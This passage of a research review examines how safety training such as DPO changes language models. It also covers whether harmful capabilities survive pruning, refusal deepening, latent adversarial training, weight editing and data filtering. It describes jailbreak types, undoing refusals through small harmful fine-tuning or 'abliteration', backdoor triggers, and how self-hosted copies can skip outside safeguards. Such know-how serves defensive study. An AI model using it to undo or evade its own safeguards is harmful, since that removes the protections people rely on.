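The experiments so far concern toxic wording rather than compliance with harmful requests. A model can swear without helping anyone do harm, or politely explain how to write malware. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied compliance in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. The team includes Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the DPO paper, and Peter Henderson, who co-wrote the paper by Qi and colleagues on the first few tokens.

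They looked for individual weights that harmful answers depend on but ordinary tasks do not. For each weight W they calculated a score:

I = W × ∂L/∂W

L is the model's loss on a harmful answer, which is high when the model gives that answer a low probability. The derivative ∂L/∂W measures how L changes as the weight W grows. Setting the weight to zero changes L by roughly −I, so a negative score I means the weight makes the harmful answer more likely. If W is 0.5 and the derivative is −0.2, the score is −0.1. Deleting the weight then raises the loss by about 0.1 and makes the answer about 10% less likely. The researchers ranked the weights by this score, excluded those that mattered most for harmless tasks, and set the top remaining ones to zero.

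They needed to prune only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion. They then tested the models with several kinds of jailbreak, scoring answers from 0 to 1 for willingness to comply and useful detail. Pruning cut harmful answers sharply in most tests, but less evenly in the hardest one, which also disabled the models' ability to refuse. In that test, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35. After pruning, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 0.13 and the 32-billion-parameter version scored 0.46.

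Three comparisons suggest that the method found something specific to harmful answers:

- Pruning the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect.
- Weights that the researchers identified from one type of harm, such as malware, also mattered for others, such as hate speech.
- When they used the method on factual knowledge, the models' ability to give harmful answers declined along with their knowledge, so the method doesn't neatly isolate every capability.

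The pruned models did about as well as before on most standard benchmarks, with the largest loss in following instructions. But pruning also raised Llama's refusal rate on harmless questions about financial advice from 2.3% to 70.1%, a serious side effect that those benchmarks did not show.

### Alignment had changed the mechanism

Orgad and colleagues found that harmful answers were easier to separate from other abilities in models that had been through safety training. When they allowed accuracy on trivia questions to fall by at most five percentage points, pruning could cut the harmfulness score by 92% in the safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B, but by only 47.5% in the version with pre-training alone.

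The most relevant evidence for DPO comes from OLMo-3-7B, whose developers released versions from successive stages of training. The researchers disabled refusal in the later versions so that pruning could not succeed just by making the models refuse more. They also allowed a loss of ten points on trivia.

| OLMo-3-7B after | Harmfulness before pruning | Largest reduction from pruning |
|---|---|---|
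| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.60 | 38.5% |
| DPO | 0.64 | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.62 | 95.6% |

All three versions were about equally harmful before pruning, so the jump after DPO isn't simply due to the model having less harmful behaviour to lose. Orgad and colleagues conclude that alignment concentrates harmful answers in a smaller and more separable set of weights, a process they call "mechanistic compression".

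This finding challenges the view that safety training leaves the mechanism for harmful behaviour unchanged and only blocks access to it. If that were true, the weights that produce harmful answers should be as entangled with other abilities after DPO as before. The finding also goes beyond the wrapper account, in which the original capability stays intact beneath a learned addition.

The evidence that DPO itself caused the change is much weaker, because it comes from one series of models and each stage added new data and more training as well as a new method. Orgad and colleagues say that identifying the cause would take a controlled experiment. Their result also does not show that Lee and colleagues were wrong about GPT-2. Harmful answers were not separable at all in the smallest Qwen2.5 model that Orgad's team tested, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-2 medium has only 355 million.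 The 2024 GPT-2 experiment also used a short, gentle training run and measured a different behaviour.

"Compressed" weights, in this sense, can still be spread across many layers. When the researchers looked for a block of neighbouring layers where pruning would have the full effect, they found none smaller than half the network in the Qwen models, and in Llama they needed 16 of the 32 layers. Refusal was far more localised, and removing its weights from five to seven neighbouring layers disabled it as effectively as removing them from the whole model.

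### The knowledge survived

Pruning made the models much worse at producing harmful answers but did not remove what they knew about harm. With help to get past their refusals, the pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the dangers, though somewhat less well than before. The average score for explanations fell from 4.6 to 4.2 out of 5 in Llama and from 5.0 to 3.9 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, and Llama wrongly flagged 32% of harmless requests, up from 2%.

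Further fine-tuning on just 30 harmful examples restored much of the lost behaviour, so even deleting the weights that harmful answers depend on did not remove the capability. This supports the part of the 2024 claim that matters most for security, that a model can stop showing a harmful capability and still keep most of what it needs to regain it.

The recovery was incomplete, however, and automated scores can overstate it. Orgad and colleagues had another model judge how useful the restored answers would be to someone with bad intentions. Answers from models they fine-tuned without pruning had a median score of 9 out of 10, and answers from the pruned models scored lower. Some of the pruned models' answers had the format and vocabulary of a harmful answer but lacked the details needed to make it work. For example, when the researchers asked for a tool to generate fake reviews, the unpruned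 Llama wrote a full specification, while the pruned one gave the tool a name and a one-sentence description.

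## How the claim was cited and what it implies for alignment methods

Researchers who cite the DPO paper mostly use it as evidence that fine-tuning in general hides capabilities without removing them, a broader claim than the group tested. They rarely mention toxic neurons or the offset in the residual stream, so Yang and colleagues' revision of that mechanism does not undermine most of these citations. The revision does matter to anyone who wants to use the paper to design a more robust alignment method.

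### What citing authors took from the paper

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reviewed unsolved questions in the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. They cite the DPO paper as "Lee et al., 2025", dating it a year after the conference. They group it with two other studies and write that current fine-tuning methods "primarily make shallow edits to existing model representations and circuitry". From this they infer that harmlessness training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, "may be cheaply undone".

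The DPO paper alone could not support that inference, because it measured toxic wording and never tested refusals. But Sharkey and colleagues also cite more direct evidence that other groups had removed refusals by further fine-tuning and by altering activations while a model ran. They are less careful later in the review, where they write that the DPO paper and work by Jain and colleagues show that simple changes can easily reverse the masking of a capability. That was true of GPT-2 but only partly true of Llama-2. The review's endorsement is also not fully independent, since Martin Wattenberg is an author of both the review and the DPO paper.

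Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, cite the DPO paper even more broadly, as one of 27 works supporting the claim that fine-tuning struggles to change a model's inner knowledge and capabilities. The only one they describe is the counting study by Jain and colleagues, which compares what fine-tuning adds to a wrapper.

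The wrapper explanation seems to have lasted better than the DPO result. In a long survey from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say safety fine-tuning is fragile because it often acts as a wrapper that suppresses capabilities without removing them. They credit this to the two papers by Jain and colleagues and do not cite the DPO paper. The omission is a little odd because the DPO paper, unlike the counting study, studied a real preference-tuning method on natural language.

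Neither group that cites the DPO paper mentions that it studied only one behaviour, one algorithm and two models that were already old. Lee and colleagues are partly responsible. They call their work a case study but also present it as a mechanistic explanation of why people can jailbreak aligned models, although none of their experiments involved a jailbreak.

### What the DPO authors proposed

Lee and colleagues end with several questions about designing alignment methods, which they leave for future work. The most ambitious is whether training could eliminate the regions that trigger toxic neurons, leaving nothing to bypass. They also ask what would happen if training updated only the weights responsible for the unwanted output. Updating only the bias terms, the constants that a layer adds whatever its input, might be enough to reproduce the offset. Developers could also add layers that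 suppress bad behaviour, which the group calls "suppression heads", or train only the late layers. Finally, Lee and colleagues ask whether it is possible to measure how easily a model can be jailbroken or un-aligned without relying on test samples.

Some of these ideas look less promising now. If toxic neurons account for at most about a quarter of DPO's effect, updating only their weights would probably leave much of the toxicity in place. Training only the bias terms would be a good test of the group's explanation, but anyone who has the weights could easily subtract the resulting constant shift. They could also delete an added layer, although the layer could still protect a model that people can only use through a company's servers.

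The proposed measurement would be valuable if someone could make it work. Developers mostly learn how fragile a model is by attacking it, and when one attack fails, others might still succeed.

### Extending safety training deeper into the response

Qi and colleagues tried to make refusals reach beyond the first few tokens. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on what they call safety recovery examples. Each combines a harmful instruction x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The model sees the instruction and the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and learns to switch to the refusal:

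L = −E[ log π_θ(r | x, h_≤k) ]

In half of the examples k is 0, which is ordinary refusal training. In the rest it is a random number up to 100.

Retraining greatly reduced the weakness it targeted. When a response already began with 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the original model continued harmfully in 42% to 57% of cases, and the retrained model in fewer than 5%. An attack that automatically searches for text to add to a prompt still succeeded about 18% of the time, down from about 37%.

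The recovery examples did not protect against harmful fine-tuning, so Qi and colleagues proposed a separate remedy for it, a loss that makes the first few tokens hard to change:

L = −E Σₜ (2/βₜ) log σ( βₜ log [ π_θ(yₜ | x, y_<t) / π_aligned(yₜ | x, y_<t) ] )

Here yₜ is token t of the training answer and π_aligned is the safety-trained model before fine-tuning. The loss resembles DPO's, but it has no rejected response and uses a separate constant βₜ for each position. At the start, each token affects the weights as much as in ordinary fine-tuning. As a token becomes more likely than it was under π_aligned, its effect shrinks, and it shrinks faster when βₜ is large. Qi and colleagues set βₜ to 2 for the second to fifth tokens and 0.1 for later tokens. Once a token is ten times more likely than it was under π_aligned, its effect is 2% of the ordinary amount when βₜ is 2 and 89% when βₜ is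 0.1.

After fine-tuning on harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful responses 88.9% of the time with the ordinary loss and 4.6% with the constrained one. But whoever runs the fine-tuning chooses the loss, so a company can impose the constrained one when customers fine-tune its model on its servers, but not on someone who has downloaded the weights.

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, kept the standard DPO loss and changed the order of the training data. They let the untrained model answer each prompt, then used a text-embedding model to compare its answer ŷ with the safe response y₊ and the unsafe one y₋:

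m = cos(ŷ, y₊) − cos(ŷ, y₋)

If the two similarities are 0.8 and 0.3, m is 0.5 and the pair counts as easy, because the model already tends toward the safe response. If they are the other way round, m is −0.5 and the pair is hard. The researchers sorted the pairs from easy to hard and trained in three stages. Within each stage they gradually widened the pool of pairs, making the easiest fraction c available at step t of T:

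c(t) = √( (1 − c₀²) t/T + c₀² )

With a starting value c₀ of 0.1, for example, the model would train on the easiest 51% of a stage's pairs a quarter of the way through and the easiest 71% halfway through. After each stage, the newly trained model became the reference model in the DPO loss.

The method reduced the rate of harmful responses to unfamiliar kinds of prompts by 13.6 percentage points and the success rate of five jailbreak attacks by 16.5 points, averaged over three models with eight or nine billion parameters. Kumar and colleagues report that it also affected tokens beyond the first few and matched standard DPO's safety with 75% of the data.

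The ordering may not fully explain the result. DPO's loss measures how far a model has moved from its reference, so replacing the reference returns the loss to its starting value and renews the pressure to separate safe responses from unsafe ones. The gap between the two jumped at the start of each new stage. The method may therefore go deeper partly because it lets the model move further from where it began. The starting models had also been "abliterated", meaning that their refusals had been removed. If that procedure only bypassed the refusals, the training may have been reviving an old ability, which is easier than teaching a new one. The five attacks work through the prompt or the start of the response, so they do not test whether the refusals would survive further fine-tuning.

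*Any-Depth Alignment* proposes a defence that needs no training and uses the signal at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The defence inserts the marker again partway through a response and either lets the model reconsider or uses a probe to decide whether to stop. Refusal rates came close to 100% even after thousands of tokens of harmful text. This suggests that late in a response the model still recognises harm, but this no longer leads it to refuse. But the defence runs alongside the model, so anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can leave it out.

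### Training against perturbed activations

In the 2024 account of GPT-2, DPO works by keeping the residual stream out of toxic regions, so anything that pushes the stream back in can restore the toxicity. Latent adversarial training prepares a model for such a push. While the model trains, an automated attacker alters its activations to draw out a harmful answer, and the model learns to refuse anyway. Sheshadri and colleagues used a targeted version with two competing goals:

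Attacker: choose δ to minimise L( g(f(x) + δ), harmful answer ), with the length of δ at most ε

Model: choose θ to minimise L( g(f(x) + δ), refusal )

The function f is the part of the model that turns a prompt x into activations, and g is the part that turns activations into text. The model's weights are θ, and L is the loss on the answer named. The attacker adds the perturbation δ to the residual stream at four layers, but only at the prompt's tokens. The limit ε matters because without it the attacker could overwrite the activations completely, and no training would help.

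They compared ordinary refusal training on Llama-3-8B with a version that added two kinds of adversarial training, one perturbing the model's input vectors and the other its inner layers. The figures are the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Type of attack | Original model | Refusal training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Another model rewrites the prompt | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
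| Response starts with harmful text | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Automated search for added text | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Search combined with many harmful examples | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

General ability declined slightly, with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, falling from 63.8% to 61.3%. In Llama-2, the method matched or outperformed an established form of adversarial training on all but one measure, using less than 1/700 of the computation.

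The Llama-3 comparison added both kinds of adversarial training at once, so it does not show how much of the gain came from perturbing the inner layers. The researchers also manually found prompts that still jailbroke the Llama-3 model. They had hypothesised that the method would help remove the circuitry behind bad behaviour, but resistance to jailbreaks cannot confirm this, because a robust bypass of that circuitry would produce the same results.

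Their unlearning experiments come closer to testing removal. When they added latent adversarial training to existing methods for erasing knowledge, the models needed substantially more examples to relearn it. They also used it to make DPO better at removing backdoors, which are behaviours planted to appear only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. It helped even when the researchers did not know the trigger.

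### Editing the weights directly

Rheeya Uppaal and co-workers took up the idea of eliminating toxicity from the weights in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* (2024). Their method needs no gradient training. They run pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences through a model, subtract the activations of one from those of the other, and remove the part that reflects ordinary language. The main directions in what remains define a toxic subspace. They then delete that subspace from the value vectors in the later layers:

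v′ = v − Pv

The matrix P picks out the part of a vector that lies in the toxic subspace. In a two-dimensional example where the toxic direction is horizontal, removing that part changes the value vector from (3, 4) to (0, 4). The neuron can still fire, but it no longer pushes the residual stream toward toxicity.

Uppaal's group reported that the edit reduced toxicity with far fewer pairs than DPO needed, and that it tolerated mislabelled data. Swapping the labels of a pair reverses its difference vector but leaves it along the same line, so the main directions stay almost the same. In DPO, a swapped pair trains the model to be toxic. The group also argued that the first step of DPO training moves the weights along similar directions with added noise, which is why they call their edit a denoised variant of that step.

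Other researchers have made more selective edits. Barez and colleagues describe PISCES, a method by Gur-Arieh and co-workers that uses a sparse autoencoder to break a model's vectors into more interpretable features. PISCES identifies the features related to an unwanted concept, finds the value vectors that contain them, and rewrites those vectors with the features reversed. Accuracy on questions about the concept falls to near chance, while the model keeps its general abilities. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), which also lists the DPO paper in its references, removes factual knowledge by updating only the weights responsible for it. It reports that removed facts are harder to relearn when the training that removes them is limited to the components that look them up.

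These methods come closer than DPO to removing a behaviour, but the behaviour can still return after the weights that produce it are changed, as it did in Orgad and colleagues' pruned models. An edit also depends on finding the right target. If toxicity has many partly independent sources, deleting a few directions will miss some of them, and deleting more increases the risk of damaging other abilities.

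### Keeping the capability out of pre-training

Barez and colleagues present filtering pre-training data as a response to the fragility of safety fine-tuning, because a capability that a model never learned cannot remain in it, merely bypassed. They cite O'Brien and co-workers, who used a multi-stage filter to remove text relevant to biological threats and then trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models on the rest. The models still resisted malicious fine-tuning after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text.

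That is far more resistance than any of the fine-tuning methods above has shown, though the capabilities and models differ. It also fits the TinyStories experiment by Jain and colleagues, although the model in that experiment that had never seen plot twists eventually caught up. Filtering probably protects best against capabilities that require much specialised knowledge, and less well against simple habits such as swearing.

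Filtering is also expensive, because a developer has to decide what to exclude before pre-training and start again if the filter missed something. Barez and colleagues add that a filtered model may still get the missing knowledge from outside tools, such as a search engine. A model that has never seen insults may also be bad at recognising them, which would make it less useful for moderating online discussion.

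### DPO after harmless fine-tuning

Despite its shallowness, DPO has held up well against some alternatives that act on a model's internals. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (September 2026), Guan, Chen and Pan compared DPO with three steering methods, which alter a model's activations as it runs but leave its weights unchanged. They gave every method the same 5,406 pairs of safe and unsafe responses and tested three models that had already had some safety training. They then fine-tuned each model on 20,000 harmless examples and tested it again, without repeating the DPO training or recalculating the steering.

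DPO had the lowest failure rate for all three models under both kinds of jailbreak, before and after the harmless fine-tuning. Two of the steering methods barely improved on the starting models. But DPO's failure rate could rise sharply, as the results for a role-play jailbreak show.

| Model | Without DPO, before | Without DPO, after | With DPO, before | With DPO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 83.3% | 84.9% | 1.3% | 41.0% |
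| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.6% | 39.3% | 0% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 23.3% | 96.2% | 6.7% | 86.9% |

After harmless fine-tuning, the largest model's failure rate rose from 6.7% to 86.9% with DPO and by almost as much without it. The fine-tuning had evidently destroyed safety behaviour that the model had before the researchers applied DPO. The smallest model shows more clearly what happened to DPO's own contribution, because its failure rate without DPO hardly changed. DPO lowered that rate by 82 percentage points before the harmless fine-tuning and by 44 points after it, so roughly half of the benefit survived, while in Llama the benefit grew.

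These results suggest that a shallow change can be fairly durable when nobody is trying to reverse it. The study used fixed jailbreaks that did not adapt to each defence, and some of its experiments had only one training run. It did not include latent adversarial training, weight editing or the methods for deepening refusals, so it does not show that DPO would outlast them. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that suppressed behaviour is more likely to return when later fine-tuning uses poorly chosen learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of steps.

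The quality of the preference data made a large difference. When Guan and colleagues trained the smallest model on all 63,094 available pairs, a jailbreak that discourages refusals succeeded 9.9% of the time. When they used only the 5,406 pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, it succeeded 0.3% of the time. Kumar and colleagues found a likely reason in the same dataset, where 82.2% of the responses labelled as preferred were unsafe. Some of the brittleness that researchers attribute to DPO may therefore come from bad training examples.

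Guan and colleagues also tested a safeguard outside the model. A probe read the activations of a separate, larger model as it processed each finished response, and any response the probe flagged was replaced with a refusal. In the 14-billion-parameter model after harmless fine-tuning, this cut the average success rate of the two jailbreaks from 50% to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%. A developer who hosts a model can add such a check without retraining the model, but the check doesn't protect copies that other people run.
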